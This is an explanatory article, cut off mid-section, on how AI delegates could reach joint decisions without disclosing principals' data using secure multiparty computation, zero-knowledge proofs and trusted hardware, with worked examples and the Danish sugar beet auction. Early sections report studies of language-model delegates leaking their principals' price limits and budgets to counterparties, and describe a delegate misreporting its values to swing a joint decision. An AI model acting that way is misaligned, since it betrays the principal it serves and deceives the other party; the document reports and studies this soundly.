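# Cryptographic cooperation without disclosure between AI delegates

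## Why AI delegates would cooperate without sharing their principals' data

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates and acts for one person, its principal. It has to know a lot about that person, such as what they can spend, what they would settle for, and which of their wishes they would give up first. Two delegates can often get more for both principals by deciding together than by acting separately. Pooling what they know would be the easy way to do this, but it would reveal each principal's affairs to the other side. Secure multiparty computation, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware let delegates reach a joint decision without revealing their principals' data to each other.

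AI delegates already trade on people's behalf. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and a delegate built on the model Claude. The delegate interviewed its principal for a few minutes, then bought and sold belongings without further input. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs that mixed stronger and weaker models, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. The people with weaker delegates did not notice that they were getting worse deals.

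A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had delegates exchange books. After a five-minute chat, a delegate ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The delegates traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. Principals therefore have a good reason to tell their delegates more, which also increases how much the delegates can disclose.

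*Scaling Trust* (2026), a research programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes many AI agents, each holding its user's private information, as the alternative to one system that sees everything. It covers only how agents deal with one another, and leaves to others the questions of whether they are capable enough and whether they want what their users want. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation made a similar distinction in a talk that Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) summarise in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*. He separated control problems, which concern whether a delegate is competent and shares its principal's preferences, from cooperation problems, which concern whether delegates reach a good result for everybody. Cooperation without disclosure belongs to the second group, and mostly takes for granted that each delegate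 is on its principal's side.

### Ana, Ben and three plans

Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on one plan for a shared project. Each has an AI delegate, which has rated plans X, Y and Z from 0 to 10 by how much they are worth to its principal.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Ana wants X and Ben wants Z. If they toss a coin between the two favourites, each can expect 5 points: Ana gets 8 or 2, Ben gets 1 or 9. Plan Y gives each of them 6 for certain. But neither delegate can see this from its own column. Ana's delegate knows that Y is a decent second best for Ana, and has no idea whether Ben could live with it. The rule "take the plan with the highest sum" finds Y. (Adding Ana's points to Ben's assumes that the two scales are comparable, which people may well dispute. They could agree on another rule, and the cryptography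 would work the same way.)

The rule takes six numbers and returns one letter, and the letter is all that anyone needs to act. The obvious procedure is for Ana's delegate to send 8, 6 and 2 to Ben's delegate and let it do the sums, but this reveals her exact numbers and the fact that X was her favourite, which the decision doesn't require. Ben's delegate can still infer something about Ana from Y winning, and no technique can prevent that, because Ben has to know the outcome.

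Sending Ana's values anyway could turn the decision against her. If Ben's delegate sees 8, 6 and 2 before it has to state its own values, it can work out that Y leads Z by a single point. It then reports Ben's value for Y as 4 instead of 6. Y's total drops to 10, so Z wins with 11, and Ben gets 9 while Ana gets 2. Ben's delegate needed Ana's numbers to work out that such a small lie would be enough.

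### How much to merge

The most basic form of cooperation between two delegates is a single trade that benefits both. Every deal in Anthropic's market was this kind of trade.

Partial merging goes further. The delegates make binding joint decisions in some matters, while their data, their goals and all other decisions stay separate. A small case is choosing among X, Y and Z by a rule that binds both. A larger one is a joint policy, a rule fixed in advance for what the delegates will do in each situation. For example, next month's choice might be between a plan worth 4 to Ana and 2 to Ben and another worth 3 to Ana and 9 to Ben. The policy selects the second because its total is higher, 12 to 6, which leaves Ana a point worse off. Ana's delegate would refuse that as a single deal unless Ben compensated her. But a policy that runs all year can benefit her, since in other months Ben will give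 up a point so that Ana can gain several.

In full merging, one agent replaces both delegates, holds all their information and assets, and pursues a weighted mix of their goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this for AI systems in 2008. If Ana's goals have weight *w* and Ben's have weight 1 − *w*, the merged agent scores plan X at 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*, plan Y at 6 whatever the weight, and plan Z at 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*. It picks Y for any *w* between 3/7 and 5/7, Z below that range and X above it. The great advantage of merging is that the delegates bargain over *w* once, and after that there is no counterpart left to bargain with or distrust. The drawback is that the merged agent must hold everything that either delegate knew.

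### Why the data stands in the way

Ana cannot make Ben's side forget her medical history once she has shared it, though she could get money refunded or leave a contract. According to ARIA, anyone who hands over sensitive data currently relies on the recipient to delete it and cannot check that this happened. This is awkward for a merger because the data has to move before the benefits arrive. If Ben's side backs out halfway, Ana has already disclosed her data and gets nothing in return. Sellers of information face a similar problem, known as Arrow's disclosure paradox, in which a buyer who has seen enough of the information to judge it no longer needs to buy it.

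The other danger is that a counterpart uses the data in bargaining. Liu (2026) measured this in *Faithful Delegates?*, a test in which delegates negotiate matters such as refunds, bills and deposits against a scripted counterparty. Liu scores each deal by its surplus, which is 0 at the worst terms the principal would accept and 1 at the best terms a faithful delegate could reach. A careful rule-based delegate averaged 0.70. The same delegate with one added sentence stating the principal's limit averaged 0.00.

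Liu tested 17 language models as delegates, and they revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. In one episode, the counterparty had offered a $140 credit on a bill. The delegate asked for $165 but mentioned in the same sentence that it needed at least $145, and it got $145.

The fall to zero is a worst case because Liu scripted the counterparty to offer exactly the limit once it had that figure. Liu grants that today's language models often fail to exploit such knowledge. In the market that Anthropic ran, one buyer's delegate announced at the outset that it had up to $100 for a bicycle and still got one for $65. But a principal would be unwise to count on counterparties failing to exploit what they learn, since the stronger models in that market already bargained better than the weaker one.

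Training can partly teach delegates to keep secrets. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5.5 disclosing a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. They attribute such lapses to training models to be helpful and honest, since a frank answer to a seller who asks how flexible the buyer is on price is both, but weakens the buyer's position. They then trained small models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct the principal's secrets from each reply, which cut leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points. Despite this large gain, a trained model can still leak a secret, and one leak is enough to expose it. Huang and colleagues note that cryptography gives guarantees for a fixed computation, whereas their training improves behaviour in open-ended talk. If Ana's delegate puts her numbers into a protocol that never shows them to Ben's side,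 her secret no longer depends on the delegate's discretion, provided the delegate doesn't also disclose them in conversation.

### The mediator

All three tools are meant to imitate a mediator, an imagined third party whom everyone trusts completely. Ana's delegate privately gives the mediator the numbers 8, 6 and 2, and Ben's delegate privately gives it 1, 6 and 9. The mediator adds them up, announces "Y", and never reveals anything else.

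Nobody has such a mediator, but cryptographers use the idea to define security exactly. They call a protocol secure if a participant can learn and do no more than it could with the mediator. Under this standard, Ben's delegate may know Y, its own numbers and whatever follows from the two together.

Whether a protocol meets the standard depends on how the parties may misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps every message and tries to learn extra information from them afterwards. A malicious party may deviate in any way: it may send invalid messages, send different messages to different parties, or stop as soon as it has what it wants. Protection against semi-honest parties is more efficient, and it may be enough for two hospitals that trust each other and only want to avoid accidental disclosure. Delegates of strangers with opposed interests should plan for malicious parties.

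**Secure multiparty computation (MPC)** replaces the mediator with messages between the delegates. They exchange their inputs in scrambled form, compute on the scrambled values and unscramble only the result. Ana has to trust the mathematics and the software that her own delegate runs. In some protocols for larger groups, she must also trust that not too many of the other delegates are colluding.

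**A zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's delegate could prove that her bank balance exceeds $10,000 without showing the balance. The proof replaces the mediator only in checking the evidence and reporting that it is in order. Ben has to trust both the mathematics and whoever produced the evidence, because the proof would still verify if the bank had signed a wrong figure.

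**Trusted hardware**, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor built to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it. Both delegates first request a remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. They then send their encrypted numbers to that program, which does the sums and outputs a "Y". This method comes closest to using a physical mediator. Ana has to trust the company that made the chip, and that nobody with access to the machine has found a way in.

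ARIA rates trusted hardware as practical today but with weaker guarantees than cryptographic methods, which it rates as still impractical for many uses. It recommends trusted hardware for low-stakes uses, and cryptography for high-stakes uses where the computation is light or the parties can tolerate the overhead.

### Secrecy, truth and enforcement

Keeping inputs secret does not ensure that they are true. A perfect mediator would keep Ana's numbers secret, but it would add up whatever the delegates told it. Ben's delegate could claim 0, 0 and 10 without having seen any of Ana's numbers, and Z would then win with 12 against 8 for X and 6 for Y. Under the definition of security, this lie is not a breach of a cryptographic protocol, because a party could tell the same lie to a perfect mediator.

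Truth is easier to establish for some inputs than for others. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the home page of a new research centre, gives the example of a delegate that vouches for a supplier's production process, carbon footprint and finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. Confidential records exist for all three claims, so the delegate can prove statements about those records. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, proposes zero-knowledge proofs for such cases but notes that cryptography can only relate one number to another. Somebody or something still has to connect the records to the actual factory.

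There is no record of how much Z is worth to Ben, so his claim that it is worth 10 can't be checked against one. A better mechanism may help. A mechanism is the rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome and perhaps payments, and under some mechanisms a delegate does best by telling the truth.

Enforcing the agreement is a separate problem. The people in Anthropic's market were colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods, so enforcement hardly came up. But Ben's delegate can hear "Y" from the mediator and still start on Z. A contract, a deposit that Ben would forfeit, or a program that controls the project's money could hold him to the result. The delegates need to set up one of these before they submit their numbers, because Ben has little reason to sign anything once he knows that Z has lost.

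## How secure multiparty computation reaches a joint decision on hidden inputs

Secure multiparty computation began with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave three solutions and proved that the same could be done for other functions of two hidden inputs.

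Ana and Ben's problem is very close to this puzzle. Without plan Y, they would only have to choose between X and Z. Ana prefers X to Z by 8 − 2 = 6 points, and Ben prefers Z to X by 9 − 1 = 8 points. Z has the higher sum exactly when Ben's margin is bigger than Ana's, so the delegates only need to find out which of two hidden numbers is larger.

The solution Yao describes in detail works for whole numbers from 1 to 10. It uses public-key encryption. Ana's delegate publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a number and keeps the decryption key secret.

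1. Ben's delegate picks a large random number *x* and encrypts it with Ana's public key, which gives *k*. Because Ben's margin is 8, it sends Ana's delegate the number *k* − 7.
2. Ana's delegate decrypts ten numbers in a row, from *k* − 7 to *k* + 2. The eighth of them is *k*, which decrypts to *x*. The other nine decrypt to meaningless numbers, and Ana's delegate can't tell which of the ten is the real one.
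3. It divides all ten results by a random prime and keeps the remainders. Because Ana's margin is 6, it leaves the first six remainders alone and adds 1 to the last four. It sends back the ten numbers and the prime.
4. Ben's delegate looks at the eighth number. If this were the remainder of *x*, Ana's margin would be at least 8. It is 1 too high, so Ana's margin is smaller, and Ben's delegate announces that Z wins.

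Taking remainders hides the place where Ana's delegate started adding 1. Without this step, Ben's delegate could find that place by encrypting each number it got back and seeing which ones gave *k* − 7, *k* − 6 and so on.

This protocol's messages grow with the number of possible values, so it would be impractical for comparing fortunes to the nearest dollar. It also handles only one comparison at a time. To choose among all three plans, the delegates could run it on pairs, but if they started with X and Z, they would learn that Z beats X, whereas a mediator would have announced only "Y".

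### What it means to learn nothing more

Cryptographers use a thought experiment called simulation to define exactly what it means to learn no more than a mediator would reveal. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the technique in full.

Take everything that Ben's delegate has at the end of a protocol: its own input, the random numbers it drew, and the messages it received. Lindell calls this its view. The protocol is secure against a semi-honest party if there is a program, the simulator, that gets only Ben's input and the result and produces a fake view that nobody can feasibly tell from a real one. If *x* is Ana's input, *y* is Ben's and *f* is the function they compute, the condition is

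simulator(*y*, *f*(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view of Ben's delegate when the inputs are *x* and *y*

for every *x* and *y*. The sign ≈ means that any program running in a reasonable time has only a negligible chance of telling the two sides apart. Ben's delegate could run the simulator itself after hearing "Y" from a mediator. So the real messages can't have given it anything that it couldn't have made up on its own.

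The earlier procedure, in which Ana's delegate sends 8, 6 and 2, fails this test. The simulator is given only 1, 6, 9 and "Y". Many different sets of values for Ana would make Y win, so the simulator cannot determine which set to put in the fake message.

Malicious parties need a stronger definition, because a party that ignores the protocol may not be using its real input, or any clear input at all. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) explain the usual solution, in which the simulator must work out from the cheating party's messages which input would explain its behaviour, and give that input to the mediator. If this always succeeds, the cheating party can do nothing to the honest side that it couldn't do by choosing an input. Yao had already pointed out that no protocol can stop a party from choosing a false input, such as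 Ben's 0, 0 and 10. The usual definition also lets a malicious party see the result first and then quit.

### Splitting numbers into shares

Many protocols that meet these definitions use secret sharing. To share Ana's 8 for plan X, her delegate draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and keeps it. It then calculates what to add to 57 to get 8 modulo 101, that is, a remainder of 8 after division by 101. The answer is 52, because 57 + 52 = 109 and 109 − 101 = 8. Ana's delegate sends the 52 to Ben's.

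Ben's delegate can learn nothing about Ana's value from the 52. If her value were 0, her delegate would have kept 49, and if it were 10, it would have kept 59. Her delegate drew its share at random, so all the possible shares are equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help Ben's side narrow them down.

Ben's delegate secret-shares its own values in the same way. Each delegate then adds the two shares it holds for a plan, which gives it a share of the plan's total. The delegates don't need to exchange messages to do this addition.

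| Plan | Ana's delegate adds | Ben's delegate adds | The two results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 57 + 30 = 87 | 52 + 72 = 23 | 87 + 23 = 9 |
| Y | 19 + 64 = 83 | 88 + 43 = 30 | 83 + 30 = 12 |
| Z | 95 + 41 = 35 | 8 + 69 = 77 | 35 + 77 = 11 |

(All sums are modulo 101.)

Neither delegate knows the totals in the last column yet. If they exchanged their shares of the totals, each could work out the other's inputs. Ben's delegate would see 9, 12 and 11, subtract its own 1, 6 and 9, and have Ana's 8, 6 and 2. In a group of twenty, each delegate would learn only the sum of the other nineteen's inputs. With only two, the delegates have to leave the totals in shares and find the largest without reconstructing any of them.

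### Multiplying hidden numbers

Comparing shared numbers takes multiplication, which is harder than addition. Suppose the delegates want the product of their values for plan Y, 6 × 6. Ana's 6 is split into 19 and 88, and Ben's into 64 and 43, so the product is (19 + 88) × (64 + 43). Multiplying this out gives terms such as 19 × 43, but only Ana's delegate has the 19 and only Ben's has the 43.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver found a way around this in the early 1990s. Before the computation starts, the delegates get shares of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* and *b* are random and *c* is their product (for example, 3, 5 and 15). Each delegate knows only its own shares, not the numbers themselves.

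The delegates now subtract *a* from Ana's value and *b* from Ben's, working on shares, and reveal the two differences to each other: *d* = 6 − 3 = 3 and *e* = 6 − 5 = 1. Ben's delegate sees that *d* is 3, but since it doesn't know *a*, this could belong to any value of Ana's. The product then follows from school algebra:

(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *c* + *d* × *b* + *e* × *a* + *d* × *e*

15 + 3×5 + 1×3 + 3×1 = 36

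Both delegates know *d* and *e* and hold shares of *a*, *b* and *c*, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, with one of them adding the final *d* × *e*. If the shares of *a* are 40 and 64, those of *b* are 77 and 29, and those of *c* are 90 and 26, Ana's delegate gets 61 and Ben's gets 76. These sum to 137, which is 36 modulo 101.

Each triple can safely be used for only one multiplication. If the delegates used the same 3 again to hide Ana's 8, they would reveal a difference of 5. Ben's delegate would compare it with the earlier difference of 3 and learn that Ana values X two points more than Y. A long computation therefore uses many triples. But the triples don't depend on anyone's data, so the delegates can make them when they are idle, before they know what they will be deciding.

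Multiplication lets the delegates use other rules, such as choosing the plan with the highest product of values. The products are 8 for X, 36 for Y and 18 for Z, so Y wins again. The highest possible product is 100, so the modulus 101 is just big enough. This rule works even if Ana's points and Ben's aren't comparable. If Ben's delegate rated everything on a scale ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the order would stay the same. The delegates mustn't reveal the products either, because Ben's delegate could divide them by its own values to find Ana's.

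Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation, because computers are built from simple gates that work on bits, and each gate has a formula. "Both *x* and *y*" is *xy*, "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, and "exactly one of *x* and *y*" is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*.

### Finding the largest total

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes a practical way to compare two shared numbers. For Y's total against Z's, adding 32 to the difference gives 32 + 12 − 11 = 33, which is 100001 in binary. The leading digit is 1 exactly when Y's total is at least as high as Z's. For X against Y, the calculation gives 32 + 9 − 12 = 29, or 011101, so the leading digit is 0.

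The delegates want that digit but can't reveal the 33, since it would show the exact gap between the plans. They mask it with a random number whose bits they hold in shares, and reveal only the masked result. Then they remove the mask in binary, still working on shares and carrying digits as in addition by hand, which leaves them with shares of the leading digit. The random number has to be far larger than the numbers being compared, or the masked result would reveal information about them. Bogetoft and colleagues used a 65-bit modulus to compare 32-bit numbers.

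For Ana and Ben, the comparisons "Y is at least as good as X" and "Y is at least as good as Z" each produce a shared 1. The delegates multiply the two and get a shared 1 for "Y wins". The same steps give a shared 0 for X and another for Z. (The delegates need an agreed rule for ties.) They then reveal only the three results for X, Y and Z, which are 0, 1 and 0 and give the same information as the mediator's "Y".

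### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Yao presented a very different method in a 1986 talk. One delegate encrypts the whole computation, and the other runs it without seeing what it is computing.

A table that lists the winner for every combination of Ana's and Ben's ratings illustrates the idea. Each person's three ratings from 0 to 10 can be combined in 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ways, so the table has 1,331 × 1,331 rows, or about 1.8 million. Ana's delegate could encrypt each row with two keys, one for Ana's ratings and one for Ben's. If Ben's delegate then gets exactly one key of each kind, it can open only one row, which contains the letter Y.

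Such a table soon becomes far too big, so Yao's method breaks the computation into gates with two input bits each and makes a four-row table for each gate. For example, the gate that decides whether Y wins has the inputs "Y beats X" and "Y beats Z". Ana's delegate generates two random strings, called labels, for each wire of the circuit, one for "no" and the other for "yes".

| Y beats X | Y beats Z | Label inside the encrypted row |
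|---|---|---|
| no (A0) | no (B0) | C0 |
| no (A0) | yes (B1) | C0 |
| yes (A1) | no (B0) | C0 |
| yes (A1) | yes (B1) | C1 |

Ana's delegate encrypts the output label in each row with that row's two input labels, shuffles the rows and sends only the encrypted entries. When Ben's delegate reaches this gate, it holds one label for each input wire, here A1 and B1. Both look like random strings, so it can't tell that they mean "yes". An extra bit attached to each label shows which row to try. Ben's delegate can decrypt only that row, which gives it C1, and it would use C1 at the next gate if there were one. Ana's delegate also sends a list of what the labels mean, but only for the final results.

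Ben's delegate needs a label for each input bit to run the circuit. A rating up to 10 takes four bits, so each side's three ratings take twelve. Ana's delegate sends twelve random-looking labels for Ana's bits. Ben's delegate can't ask for the labels for Ben's bits without revealing his ratings. But if Ana's delegate sent both labels for each of Ben's bits, Ben's delegate could run the circuit repeatedly with different ratings and infer Ana's ratings from which changes altered the winner.

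The solution is oblivious transfer, in which a sender has two secrets and a receiver gets the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Lindell sets out a version for one-bit secrets. The sender picks a scrambling function that anyone can apply but only the sender can undo. The receiver sends two numbers. It makes one by scrambling a number it knows and picks the other directly, so it doesn't know what that one would unscramble to. The sender unscrambles both, masks one secret with each result, and sends both masked secrets. The receiver can remove only the mask made from the number it knows. Both numbers it sent look random, so the sender can't tell which one was made by scrambling.

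This version works only if the receiver is semi-honest. Lindell points out that a receiver that makes both numbers by scrambling can read both secrets without the sender noticing. Garbled circuits have a similar weakness, but there the circuit's builder can cheat. Ana's delegate could build a circuit that outputs one of Ben's ratings instead of the winner, and Ben's delegate couldn't see this from the encrypted tables. Designers can stop such cheating in several ways, all of which add overhead. *SoK*, a survey of these protocols by De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), lists commitments, authentication codes attached to the hidden values, and zero-knowledge proofs, sent with every message, that the sender followed the rules.

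Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that any secure computation can be built from oblivious transfer without further assumptions. Besides its use in garbled circuits, oblivious transfer can multiply secret-shared values. When both values are single bits, Ben's delegate holds one share bit of each, so its shares have four possible combinations. Ana's delegate prepares an answer for each combination and masks all four answers with a random bit, which it keeps as its own share of the product. Ben's delegate then uses oblivious transfer to pick the answer that matches its bits.

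### Rounds and data

A garbled circuit needs the same small number of messages however long the computation is, since Ana's delegate can send all the tables at once. With secret sharing, by contrast, the delegates have to exchange messages whenever one multiplication depends on the result of another. This slows the computation most when the delegates are far apart, because each exchange takes longer. An earlier protocol took more than 100 rounds of messages for a comparison. Bogetoft and colleagues reduced this to fewer than 20, and then to fewer than 10 with a further trick.

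Secret sharing sends much less data for arithmetic. A multiplication with a Beaver triple costs each party two numbers, not counting the work of making the triple, and an addition costs nothing. A garbled circuit has to build a multiplication out of many gates, and even an efficient version sends two encrypted entries for every "both" gate. ("Exactly one" gates can be free.)

De Viti and colleagues tested many protocols on comparing, sorting, inner products and matrix multiplication, and found that none was best overall. They advise choosing a protocol based on the operations the computation mostly performs. Garbled circuits and other methods that work on bits suit comparisons, while arithmetic on shares suits sums and products. Choosing among three plans consists almost entirely of comparisons, but scoring each plan on hundreds of weighted criteria would be mostly arithmetic. Some protocols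 switch between the two forms during the computation.

### How many parties may collude

In the 1980s, cryptographers proved that parties can securely compute any function they could compute openly. Yao's 1982 paper covers two parties, and the number of bits they exchange grows in proportion to the size of the circuit that computes the function. In 1987, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended this to any number of parties, even if all but one collude.

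Secure computation works for any function, so it can also determine the outcome of a negotiation. Yao gives the example of Alice selling Bob a house, each with a negotiating strategy in mind. If they number all the possible strategies, the outcome is a function of two hidden numbers, and they can compute it without negotiating. Each learns the price, or that there is no deal, and nothing about the other's strategy beyond what that result implies. This was a curiosity in 1982, because people can't write down their strategies in full. An AI delegate is a program, so in principle its strategy could be the input, although a circuit for a large language model would be enormous.

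The results of Yao and of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson rest on hardness assumptions, which say that some calculation, such as undoing the scrambling function, would take impossibly long. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson showed in 1988 that larger groups don't need these assumptions, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently found much the same. If every pair of parties has a private channel, secrecy holds against unlimited computing power as long as the colluding parties are semi-honest and make up less than half of the group. If they are malicious, they must make up less than a third. That limit rises to just under half if the parties also have a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to hear the same message, and accept a tiny chance of error.

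The limit of one half comes from how these protocols multiply. Suppose a third person, Cleo, joins with her own delegate. Ana's delegate hides the 8 in a straight line, 8 + 5*x*, choosing the 5 at random. It keeps the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 13, and gives Ben's delegate the height at *x* = 2, which is 18, and Cleo's the height at *x* = 3, which is 23. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 8 at *x* = 0, but one point alone is consistent with every possible hidden value. Adding two hidden numbers means adding their lines, which gives another line, but multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Three delegates have just enough points, and with one more exchange they can turn the product back into a line. In general, hiding a value from *t* colluders takes a curve of degree *t*. A product then has degree 2*t* and needs 2*t* + 1 points,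 so *t* must be less than half of the group.

Two delegates are too few, because guarding against even one curious party would take three points. No other protocol avoids this limit, as a small example shows. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a secret yes or no and want to learn only whether both answers are yes. Each message depends on the sender's answer, the sender's random choices and the conversation so far. The probability of any given conversation is therefore the product of one factor that depends on Ana's answer and another that depends on Ben's.

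If Ben said no, he mustn't learn Ana's answer, so each conversation must be as likely when Ana said yes as when she said no. Ana's factor in that probability is therefore the same for both of her answers. By the same argument, Ben's factor is the same for both of his. But then Ana, having said yes, sees the same conversations with the same probabilities whatever Ben said, so she can't find out whether they agree.

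A hardness assumption breaks this deadlock. The conversations differ, but nobody can find the difference in a feasible amount of time. Oblivious transfer works this way, and MIT lecture slides note that it "can only be computationally secure".

Ana and Ben could also bring in a third machine that has no data of its own and only holds shares. They would no longer need the assumption, and the protocol would typically be faster, but each would have to trust that the machine isn't secretly working with the other. De Viti and colleagues recommend the smallest group that gives enough protection, because overhead often grows faster than the number of parties.

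### The Danish sugar beet auction

The first large practical use of secure multiparty computation took place in Denmark on 14 January 2008 and relied on three parties. Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contracts with Danisco, the country's only beet processor. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, contracts had to move quickly to the farms where growing beet was still profitable. Farmers had mostly traded contracts in private deals, and they now needed a national market.

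The organisers chose a double auction, in which each farmer states how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and an auctioneer finds the price at which supply meets demand. Choosing an auctioneer was difficult. The bids showed how productive and well off each farmer was, and Danisco could have used this information when it renegotiated the contracts. Danisco wouldn't let the growers' association, DKS, run the auction alone, because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive.

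Three servers shared the auctioneer's job. Danisco, DKS and the research project SIMAP, to which Bogetoft and colleagues belonged, each ran one. A program in each farmer's browser split the bid into shares and encrypted them for the servers. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation unlocked its server with a USB stick and a password.

The servers could add up their shares of supply and demand at each of the 4,000 possible prices without exchanging messages. They then compared total demand with total supply at the middle price, used the result to choose the upper or lower half of the range, and repeated this until they found the price, which took about 12 comparisons. Unlike Ana's and Ben's delegates, the servers could safely reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knows the final price can work out every result. At the end they revealed the price and how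 much each farmer would buy or sell at it.

Bogetoft and colleagues report 1,229 bidders. Each could submit one bid to buy and another to sell, and Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids. The input consisted of about 9 million separate numbers. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about thirty minutes, and bidders traded rights to grow around 25,000 tons of beet. The three servers were ordinary laptops, and in test runs of this size they spent more time decrypting the farmers' shares than comparing totals.

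The organisers also considered a simpler scheme, in which one party would strip the names from the encrypted bids and another would decrypt them and find the price. They rejected it because the second party would have seen what farmers were willing to trade at every other price. Even without names, this information could have helped Danisco set its terms.

The protection was weaker than delegates acting for strangers would need. The protocol assumed semi-honest servers, and any two of the three could have pooled their shares and read every bid. Collusion was unlikely because Danisco and the growers had opposing interests. The organisers accepted the risk because none of the three parties running the servers seriously suspected the others of an attack, and none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. They also left out protection against farmers who tampered with the bidding program,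 since they thought the risk too small to justify it. In a survey after bidding, about 80% of the farmers who replied said the confidentiality of their bids mattered to them. The organisers later ran the auction a second time.

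## From one decision to a continuing joint policy, and what it costs

The Danish servers were finished once they found a price. Delegates that cooperate for a year need a joint policy covering many situations, and their choices now affect which situations they face later. Suppose plan Y would use up the project's budget, so that next month's best plan would be worth only 4 points to Ana and Ben together, while Z would leave enough money for a plan worth 10. If the delegates count next month's points at 90% of their value, Y scores 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 and Z scores 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. Z is the better choice, although Y has the higher sum for this month.

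Looking ahead takes far more arithmetic than adding six numbers. Anyone who reads the finished policy can also infer much more about Ana's and Ben's values than they could from a single decision, because it lists what the delegates would do in every situation, including those that never arise. To prevent this, the delegates can keep the policy in shares and reveal one action at a time.

### A policy that neither side can read

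*Oblivious Markov Decision Processes* (Alsayegh, Fuentes and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for a rented robot. The user doesn't want to reveal the task to the rental company, and the company treats its knowledge of how the robot moves as a trade secret.

They model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. Both parties know the possible states *s* (the squares of a floor plan) and actions *a* (such as moving west). The user supplies the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, like the 90% above. The company supplies *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* takes the robot from *s* to *s′*. The value of a state is what the robot can expect to collect from there on if it always acts in the best way:

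*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*)]

The sum runs over all states *s′*, and the best action in *s* is the one that gives the maximum. Neither party can find this action alone, because the formula depends on both the user's *R* and γ and the company's *T*.

Both parties therefore secret-share their numbers and solve for *V* on the shares. They first turn the formula into a linear program for finding the smallest values that satisfy *V*(*s*) ≥ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*) for every state and action. The standard simplex method solves it with additions, multiplications and comparisons. Updating *V* repeatedly until it settles would be simpler, but it takes longer when γ is close to 1, so the running time would reveal something about the user's γ. With simplex, planning on a 12-square grid took around half an hour for every γ that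 Alsayegh and colleagues tried.

The parties end up with shares of the best action for each state. The robot then looks up its actions one by one:

1. It writes its position as a list with a 1 for the current square and a 0 for every other square, and secret-shares the list.
2. The two parties multiply the list by the policy, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives them shares of the action for the current square.
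3. The company sends its share to the robot, which reconstructs the action and moves. The company learns neither the square nor the action.
4. At the next lookup, the parties check on shares whether the last action could have taken the robot from its old square to the new one. If the probability is zero, the company stops cooperating.

The robot could read out much of the policy by claiming to be in one square after another, so the company also caps the number of lookups. A cap of 1.5 times the square root of the number of states, for instance, allows four lookups on 9 squares and eight on 33. The check in step 4 shows only that the robot's claim is plausible, so it catches few false claims when the robot's movements are very uncertain.

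The security argument has a gap. The protocol hides numbers in lines and curves, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did, and Alsayegh and colleagues claim it is secure without a hardness assumption. Two parties can't get that security when they multiply hidden numbers, as the example with two secret yes-or-no answers showed. A real deployment would need a third machine or a different way of multiplying, such as oblivious transfer, and its running times would differ from the published ones.

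In simulations on one desktop computer, planning took up to several hours for grids of 9 to 33 squares. A physical robot and a base station, both running on cheap Raspberry Pi computers, needed 4.36 minutes to plan for 9 squares. On average, the work grows with the cube of the number of states. A situation described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, about 31 times as many as the largest of these grids, so planning for it would take about 30,000 times as long, which means years instead of hours.

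Approximation makes planning much faster. Alsayegh and colleagues assumed that *V* changes evenly across the floor, which leaves only three unknown numbers, and they kept a random sample of about 256 constraints. Planning for 120 to 240 squares then took less than half an hour, and the approximations had little effect on the chosen actions. Assuming even change suits a robot heading for one goal, because neighbouring squares have similar values. Ana and Ben's year of shared decisions cannot be laid out on a floor in this way, so their delegates would first have to find a few features that predict how good a situation is.

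Otherwise the method carries over to them quite easily. Each delegate would secret-share its table of rewards, and they could add the two tables on shares without communicating. If both delegates can see which situation they are in, they can skip the hidden lookup and open the action for that situation.

### Many delegates with linked choices

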